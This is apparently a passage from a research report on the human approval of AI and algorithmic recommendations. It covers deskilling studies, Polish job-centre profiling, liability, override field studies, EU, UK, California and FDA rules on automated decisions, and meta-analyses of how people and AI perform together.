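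The researchers didn't assign patients or periods at random, so they couldn't rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients or an effect of the season. Examinations with AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate without AI. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain that, since the doctors had the software's help.

In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They found no lasting loss in how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

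| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Among the inexperienced doctors, the difference between the first and last phases disappeared after adjustment for the patients they saw, though some did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one.

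The Polish study measured how doctors performed without AI while they were still using it on other patients, and the Norwegian study measured this after doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using AI, and mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when they had AI. If AI changes where people look, their performance can drop within weeks even if they still have the skill. The Polish study is closer to an approval step, because approvers use suggestions daily and have to notice when one is wrong. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

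Neither study tests Bainbridge's prediction about people who learn the work with automation from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It looks back at the independent work of six endoscopists and reports better results for those who had trained with AI. This is the opposite of what Bainbridge would predict, but six people are too few to settle the question. A trainee may also learn where to look from a mark on a video, while a new officer learns little about how to read a bank statement from "Suspend payment". Offices could have officers decide some files without a suggestion, both to give them practice and to measure their unaided skill.

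### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Polish job centre clerks could formally reject the software's suggestions but lacked much of what they needed to do so. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the software used 24 pieces of information. Eight, such as age and gender, came from registration, and the rest came from an interview in which the clerk matched each answer to a fixed list. The software scored the answers and proposed a profile, which the clerk could accept or change.

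About two-thirds of people went into the second profile, which received most of the help. The last profile, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness, included about a third. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes this group as formally excluded from most job programmes.

According to AlgorithmWatch, early statistics showed that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 profiles. The share later stayed below 4%. The true error rate is unknown, but if 10% of profiles were wrong, changing 1% of profiles would have corrected at most a tenth of the errors, and changing 4% would have corrected at most 40%. Clerks accepted nearly all profiles even though, in a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

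AlgorithmWatch reports that most clerks who accepted a profile lacked the time to consider it in detail, and that clerks feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Niklas notes in *Profiling the unemployed* that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Clerks had to justify a profile only if it differed from the software's.

Clerks also had trouble knowing what would count as a mistake. The software didn't show them the formula, which the ministry had adjusted to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the other two. The ministry later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. A clerk might see that someone needed training, but the proposed profile partly reflected how the ministry wanted to divide its budget.

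The low override rate also hides some disagreement. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks who were critical of the algorithm hesitated to overrule it openly, and some worked around it instead. A clerk could influence the profile by choosing a different answer from the list, and the record would then show that the clerk agreed with the software. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many clerks let the computer decide, others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to match what the unemployed person expected. These workarounds may have helped people, but an auditor couldn't tell whether a clerk had corrected a mistake or done someone a favour.

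*How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. It identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as four kinds of influence on the clerks. A better screen would have changed only the technology and left the clerks with the same supervisors and workload. The government abandoned profiling after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified the data to be used, a ruling that didn't depend on how well the clerks reviewed the profiles.

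### The moral crumple zone

The clerks feared blame for changing a profile, but people can also be blamed for accepting a machine's mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest person in an automated system can similarly take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

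One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many accounts blamed on the operators. A light in the control room had misled them about a valve that was stuck open. The light showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, not that the valve had closed. An officer would be in the same position if they approved a suspension because the screen showed "income verified" when the software had only requested the verification.

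An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) supports part of her argument. Participants assigned blame for imagined crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

Green (2022) similarly argues that, in government, policies requiring human oversight let software vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm. He wants agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports their proposed form of oversight, then get democratic approval before adopting the algorithm.

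Elish's cases show that blame can fall on the wrong person, but not how often it does. Some approvers deserve at least part of the blame, such as an officer who had the bank statement, enough time and the authority to refuse, but approved the suspension without reading it. The five needs at the start of this section help to distinguish such an officer from one whose approval was a formality.

### When liability favours following or overriding

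Legal risk can push an approver toward accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that American malpractice law protects doctors who provide standard care. If an AI recommends an unusual treatment, rejecting it is therefore legally safer for the doctor, even when the treatment would be better for the patient. Doctors would then use AI mainly to confirm what they were already going to do.

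Jurors may judge doctors partly by how they respond to an AI's advice. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors in imagined cases in which a patient was harmed. Doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it, but rejecting advice to give unusual care gave doctors no similar protection.

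Disagreeing with the software can also count against the approver in court. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About half sided with the patient when the AI had missed it too, but nearly three-quarters did so when the AI had found it. A radiologist who expects to be judged this way has a reason to report whatever the software marks, including false alarms. The added legal risk is the extra penalty *b* in the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, imposed here by the courts rather than the employer. However, these were imagined cases, and real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

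### Holding approvers to account

Accountability can still make people check more carefully. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 with a simulated flight task. Participants held accountable for overall performance or for accurate decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than the others. But in an experiment with professional pilots published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect from imposing accountability. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, perhaps because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

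What people are accountable for also matters. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that people's probability judgements were better calibrated when they had to explain how they reached them. Holding people accountable for how accurate their judgements turned out to be didn't help, and made the judgements noisier. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thinking when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy and hasn't revealed its own view. The Polish clerks, by contrast, had to justify a decision only when they departed from the answer the software had already proposed.

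Judging officers by results is also unfair when decisions involve risk. If a wrongful suspension is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, as assumed earlier, the officer should keep paying a claimant who has a 20% chance of not being entitled. One in five such payments will be wrong. If the office punishes officers for those, they will learn to suspend payments they should continue. A supervisor who looks at process would instead ask whether the officer opened the bank statement and gave a sound reason.

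### Field studies of overrides

All of this assumes that approvers would make good use of more freedom to refuse. Some of the best evidence that they can comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its software uses administrative records to estimate how likely a child is to end up in care, but the screener also hears the caller. For a time, a fault made the software show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were affected, so they must have relied on other information, such as the call or the family's records.

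A 2022 study of the same hotline by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues found that the screeners also reduced a racial disparity. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was nine points. The smaller gap shows that the screeners weren't simply approving the scores, though it doesn't prove that their individual decisions were better.

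Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers inferred it from differences between judges who received similar cases. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

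Studies of businesses have found similar results. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that used a test to recommend job applicants. Managers who overrode more of the recommendations hired people who left sooner. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants' overrides of a stocking tool lowered profits on average. The overrides raised profits for products whose sales were still growing, where past data was less useful to the tool.

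An override can make a prediction worse without being a mistake. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia courts that gave judges a risk score for sentencing. Young defendants often had high scores, because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges systematically treated them leniently. This limited how much the scores could reduce reoffending. But the leniency also followed a long tradition of regarding young people as less culpable, which a prediction of reoffending doesn't take into account. Before an office calls an override an error, it has to decide whether the approver misjudged the facts or was pursuing a legitimate aim that the software doesn't account for.

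Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right, which restates the earlier condition for approval to reduce errors. This assumes that the aim is agreed, there are two possible actions, and both kinds of mistake matter equally. In the first example, only 30 of the benefits officers' 68 overrides (44%) were right. But 68 overrides are too few to tell whether that was bad luck, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 56%. To tell a true rate of 44% from 50%, the office would need to audit roughly 280 overrides, which would come from about 4,000 files at these officers' override rate.

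## What the law counts as a human decision

Many legal duties depend on whether a person made the decision, not on whether human approval improved it. If software made the decision, the organisation may need a legal basis for automating it, and may have to explain the result and let people contest it. If the software only made a suggestion, some or all of these duties no longer apply. Designers therefore have a reason to add an approver even when they don't expect the approver to catch errors.

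In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber almost €825 million for unlawful automated decision-making (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that 171 French drivers had complained. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that no human reviewed the deactivations and that Uber has appealed.

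If an employee had clicked "approve" on each deactivation, the regulator would have had to decide whether the clicks counted as human decisions. European and British regulators look for meaningful human involvement, which means that a person's review counts only if it could change the outcome. Some of the relevant rules do not apply yet.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Applies since May 2018 |
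| UK replacement for Article 22 | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Final, with duties from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| US guidance on medical decision support | Current version issued on 29 January 2026; not binding |

### Solely automated decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and automatically refusing an online credit application counts as similarly significant. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent,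 it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that EU privacy regulators adopted in 2017, a person's click is not enough to exempt a decision from Article 22, even though the word "solely", read literally, would exempt it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes their requirement that human involvement be "not a token review". The guidelines also state that organisations can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

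### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered where such a decision takes place in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked what data SCHUFA held on her, it disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

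The Court held that the score itself was an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank usually couldn't because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. Two companies could then escape the rules by dividing the scoring and the refusal between them.

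In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court looked at real authority rather than formal authority. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the outcome depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff took part but almost always followed the scores. This reading is plausible, but the Court didn't examine how bank staff handled applications and set no percentage above which reliance becomes too strong.

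"Almost all" refers to how often a low score leads to a refusal, so a regulator would need to know that rate rather than how often clerks follow scores overall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 loan applicants have low scores, and a clerk departs from the score only ten times, each time to grant a loan to a low-scoring applicant. The clerk follows 99% of all scores but 90% of the low ones. If only 20 applicants had low scores, the same ten departures would mean that the clerk overruled half of the low scores.

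The Court addressed explanations again in February 2025, in case C-203/22. Rijo reports that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they claim the explanation would reveal a trade secret, they must submit that claim to an authority or a court rather than simply refuse.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may make most significant decisions this way if they tell the people affected about the decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply when a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

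The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though it requires organisations to consider how far a decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposed more detailed criteria in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should:

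- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The criteria apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. Designing the system or typing in its data doesn't count as meaningful involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clock flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful even though the automated flag prompted the review.

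These criteria affect some remedies for approval fatigue. If a benefits office sends only its riskiest suspensions to an officer and lets the software carry out the rest, the suspensions the officer doesn't see are automated decisions under the draft. UK law may still permit them, but the office then has to provide the safeguards.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment, makes the incentive to add an approver explicit. Employers can build in meaningful involvement, which takes their decisions outside these rules, or automate the decisions and apply the safeguards. A job applicant whose file gets a poor but legally sufficient review may therefore have fewer rights to challenge the result than one rejected outright by software. But the new law weakens the incentive to add a nominal approver, because a company that can lawfully automate a decision and offer an appeal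 gains less from doing so than one that can't automate the decision at all.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The consultation on the draft guidance closed in May, and a statutory code of practice on AI is to follow.

The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore seem not to count as entirely automated even if the officer who could reject it had no time to read the file. The ordinary test applies to police and other law enforcement bodies, but they may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful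 human involvement, though this review can come after the decision has taken effect.

### California's definition of a reviewer

California's rules apply to businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, lending and healthcare. These businesses will have to notify people before using it, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. For example, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

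The rules cover technology only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by supplying a score that the person uses as a key factor. Businesses using many suggestion-only systems would have had the same duties as those using automated ones. The regulator dropped this wording before it finalised the rules in July 2025. A business now avoids those duties if its reviewer meets the three conditions, so whether the duties apply depends much more on whether the reviewer really does the analysis.

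### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act instead lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is entitled to public benefits. Adding an approver doesn't remove a system from the list. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a psychological problem that the Act is unusual in naming directly. But awareness is a weak remedy, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong directives. Article 26 also requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and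 authority, and to support them.

When software identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second person adds much less if both people tend to accept the same false matches, as can happen when several approvers read one model's arguments.

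Article 6(3) exempts systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk of harm, including because they don't materially influence the outcome. Such a system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, prepare for an assessment, or detect departures from past decision patterns without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless there is proper human review. The second and fourth conditions favour software that is used after a person has reached a judgement, the order that reduced anchoring in the X-ray study.

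The exemption for preparatory tasks gives providers a reason to play down what their software does. Yet preparation can settle much of a decision, as it seems to have done in the judgement-calls trial, where the agent influenced the recommendation mainly through earlier choices. The exemption does not cover listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Software that sorts a claimant's documents by type might qualify, but software that rates how likely the claimant is to be hiding income would not.

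None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Meanwhile, EU employers and benefits offices must still comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

### A list or a single recommendation in US medical software

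In the United States, the design of the software can determine whether it counts as a medical device. Devices may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company can sell them. Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart traces.
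2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads mammograms is therefore a device however carefully a radiologist checks it, and so is software that advises patients directly.

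The FDA (2022) based its interpretation of the third criterion on automation bias, arguing that a user given one specific answer is "more likely to accept a single output as correct" without considering other information. A list of treatment options, even in order of priority, could qualify for the exemption, but a single treatment recommendation or a risk score for a disease could not. The experiments on option sets don't show that a list reliably prevents over-reliance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the agency has cited only one paper, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias.

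Frier Levitt, a law firm, reports criticism that the rule made developers add artificial choices where clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. For example, a developer could formally comply by listing two unsuitable antibiotics below the right one, which would give the doctor more to read and two wrong options to choose from. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the agency had gone beyond the statute.

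The FDA issued a revised version of its guidance on 6 January 2026 and another on 29 January. Software that gives one specific recommendation still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems. The agency would still oversee software that makes a prediction for the next 24 hours.

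Cooley overstates the change when it says the revision allows software with a single recommendation to count as a non-device. The agency can withdraw its leniency for a product or a whole category if it later decides that controls are necessary (DLA Piper, 2026). The leniency also depends on knowing that only one option is appropriate, and the software may have wrongly ruled out the others.

The discussion of automation bias now appears under the fourth criterion, without the claim about single outputs. Developers should describe the intended users, the data the software needs, how they built and tested it, and any missing information about the patient. The agency doesn't accept software for urgent decisions under this criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the recommendation. But a doctor with a hundred routine recommendations to review may also lack time to check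 each one. The guidance requires that the intended user be able to review the basis for a recommendation, which doesn't prove that doctors in a busy clinic will review it.

### One clerk under five sets of rules

Suppose a clerk at a large employer screens job applicants in the EU, the UK and California. Software scores each applicant and recommends an interview or a rejection, and the clerk accepts 990 of 1,000 recommendations. The US medical rules don't cover hiring, so the last row of the table is about a hypothetical doctor who accepts treatment recommendations just as often.

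| Rules | What matters | What 99% acceptance means |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the clerk has real influence on the result | A warning sign, especially if almost every low score leads to rejection |
| UK law and draft guidance | Whether the clerk properly assesses each case | Not decisive, but the employer needs evidence of real assessment |
| California | Whether the clerk understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Not decisive |
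| EU AI Act | What the software does | Doesn't affect its category, since software that profiles applicants is high-risk whoever decides |
| US medical software | What the software is intended to let the doctor check | Doesn't by itself decide whether the software is a device |

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether reviewers assessed the outputs. Two clerks could each accept 990 of 1,000 recommendations, but one who spends four minutes on each file (about 67 hours in total) has time to assess them, while one who spends five seconds (83 minutes in total) does not.

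The slower clerk's position under the SCHUFA judgment is less clear. If she agrees with almost every low score because she has independently reached the same view, her decisions match the score without necessarily depending on it. Her employer could collect evidence of this by having her record her own assessment before she sees the score. A log that shows only 990 acceptances would not distinguish her from the faster clerk.

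None of the five sets of rules requires the approver to catch a minimum share of errors. If 50 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and all ten of the slower clerk's rejections were justified, she would have caught 20% of the errors. If she had the right training, authority and records, her review could satisfy the UK and California tests even though 40 applicants received the wrong result.

### Green's case against oversight rules

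In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that this gap undermines the whole approach. He examined 41 policies and found three kinds of rule. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some emphasise that officials may overrule the software, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

He argues that all of them depend on people accurately judging an algorithm's advice and correcting its mistakes, which people generally can't do. Explanations and instructions to use discretion don't reliably fix this. The presence of a person still reassures the public, so a government can adopt a system it couldn't defend if the system acted alone.

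In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, although the company that made it kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the score's limits and told judges that the score must not determine the sentence. The judges' discretion was central to the court's reasoning, but a judge who can't see how the factors were weighted has little basis for deciding how far to discount the score.

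Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify both the algorithm and its form of oversight, with evidence, to a democratic body that could reject them. The benefits office might have to test its officers on files with known answers. In the first example, such a test would have found 58 errors per 1,000 files with the officers' review and 50 without it. The office would then have to redesign the review, or argue that it prevents the most harmful errors, before it could present its officers as a safeguard.

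### Replies to Green

People sometimes do oversee algorithms as the rules assume. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County followed wrong scores less often than right ones, without knowing which were wrong. This counts against a general claim that oversight fails, but it fits Green's proposal, since the county could present such evidence when it asked for approval. An agency shouldn't assume that its own staff will do as well as those screeners, because in the bail study 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

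In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list reasons to involve a person besides catching errors, such as treating people with dignity, justifying a decision and slowing a process down. A claimant may reasonably want an official to hear their explanation even if this doesn't lower the error rate. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do and to regulate the person and the software as one system. An agency could then defend a hearing as a way to show respect, but couldn't also use it as proof that the software is accurate.

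Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or biased and argues that institutions should plan for this. His suggestions include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, making some decisions collectively and holding overseers to account. Like Green, he relies on institutions to check the approver. They differ mainly in how much they require before the system goes into use.

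A small agency may not be able to run a good experiment, as the proposal requires, and the manual process it wants to replace may never have passed one. Blocking the software could then preserve a process that makes more mistakes. A fair test would compare the new arrangement with the current one, perhaps in a limited trial. Approval before launch can also go out of date as the software changes or staff lose practice, so the agency would need to repeat the test.

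Green's proposal concerns governments, but many of the rules above also cover private employers and lenders, which have no elected body to approve their software. The AI Act requires a weaker form of advance justification from public bodies and some private organisations. Before using certain high-risk systems, they must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and describe how human oversight will work. They must then notify a regulator of the results, but they don't need its approval or evidence that their overseers catch errors.

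## What approval costs and what judgement it buys

In the largest collections of experiments, people do better with AI than alone. But on average, a person and an AI together do worse than whichever of them is better alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

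As in the benefits example, the test of an approval step is whether people improve on the AI's own decisions, which depends heavily on who is better at the task. When people were better, they and the AI together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was below the AI alone. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so the results apply directly to approval.

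The type of task mattered too. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from fixed options (−0.27), but possibly better when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19, with an interval that includes zero). An approver who rewrites a draft may therefore add more than one who clicks "accept" or "reject".

Results differed greatly between experiments, and the average may slightly understate how well the combination performs. The researchers identified the better partner from the same scores they used for the comparison, so luck can raise the score the combination has to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

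### Newer experiments with generative AI

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers, rerunning the search on a schedule. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

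Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether people improved on the AI's work. The agents also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to describe outdated models. As models improve, the AI should outperform the person on more tasks, and on those tasks the person's involvement lowers accuracy.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which physicians' median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

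Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. The 2026 analysis found a statistically significant association, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. For the benefits office, dividing the work could mean the officer phones claimants about unexplained deposits while the software checks the arithmetic, instead of both assessing the whole file.

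### More willingness to use an algorithm, less accuracy

People may accept a system more readily if they can overrule it, even if doing so causes some harm. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people, mostly students in Zurich. Participants used nine facts about each of a set of American pupils to predict how the pupil had ranked, from 0 to 100, in a national maths test. They could take their estimates from an algorithm or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. The researchers had matched the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two points.

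Members of one group had to submit the algorithm's estimate unchanged if they chose to use it, and they chose it 66% of the time. Letting the other group adjust the estimate first raised that share by seven percentage points. But the adjustments made the predictions worse, with an average error of 18.0 points in the group that could adjust and 17.4 in the group that couldn't.

Participants changed 63% of the estimates, but they did not focus on the largest errors. They adjusted 60% of estimates that were at least 26 points out, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and they adjusted them by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed as an emergency brake. That is less damning than it sounds, because participants saw the same nine facts as the algorithm. Nothing in those facts identified a pupil who had done far better than they suggested, so nobody could have spotted the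 largest errors by reading more carefully. An officer who knows about the sister's loan, by contrast, has information that the algorithm lacks.

Whether greater uptake makes up for the lost accuracy depends on how accurate people are when they refuse the algorithm. Suppose 66% of an office's staff would use an algorithm they couldn't adjust, with an average error of 17.4 points, and 73% would use one they could adjust, with an average error of 18.0 points. Letting staff adjust it lowers the office's overall error only if those who refuse the algorithm are wrong by more than about 24 points on average. In the experiment, what people used instead was as accurate as the algorithm, so higher uptake brought no gain in accuracy.

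### The governance burden

Approval imposes a governance burden even when the approver changes nothing. This burden is the time and money that an organisation spends on review, training, records and audit, plus the delay they cause. Official estimates exist for most parts of it, though they date from before the EU adopted the AI Act.

| Part | Official estimate | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
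| Staff for oversight | €6,400 a year, for a tenth of a data scientist's time | How many cases people read |
| Software for oversight | €500, plus nine hours of work | How often the system changes |
| Training | Eight hours of work, about €256 | How many approvers there are and how often they leave |
| Records | €4,390 a year | How much the organisation has to document |
| Audit of the quality system | €1,000–2,000 a day at first, then €300 an hour | How complex the system is |
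| Delay | None | How long cases wait for an approver |

Most of these figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the European Commission used in drafting the Act. It estimates that human oversight costs €7,764 a year for an average system worth €170,000, and that all five requirements it examined together cost €29,277, or 17% of the system's value. The audit rates come from the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which estimates recurring costs at €5,000–8,000 a year per application.

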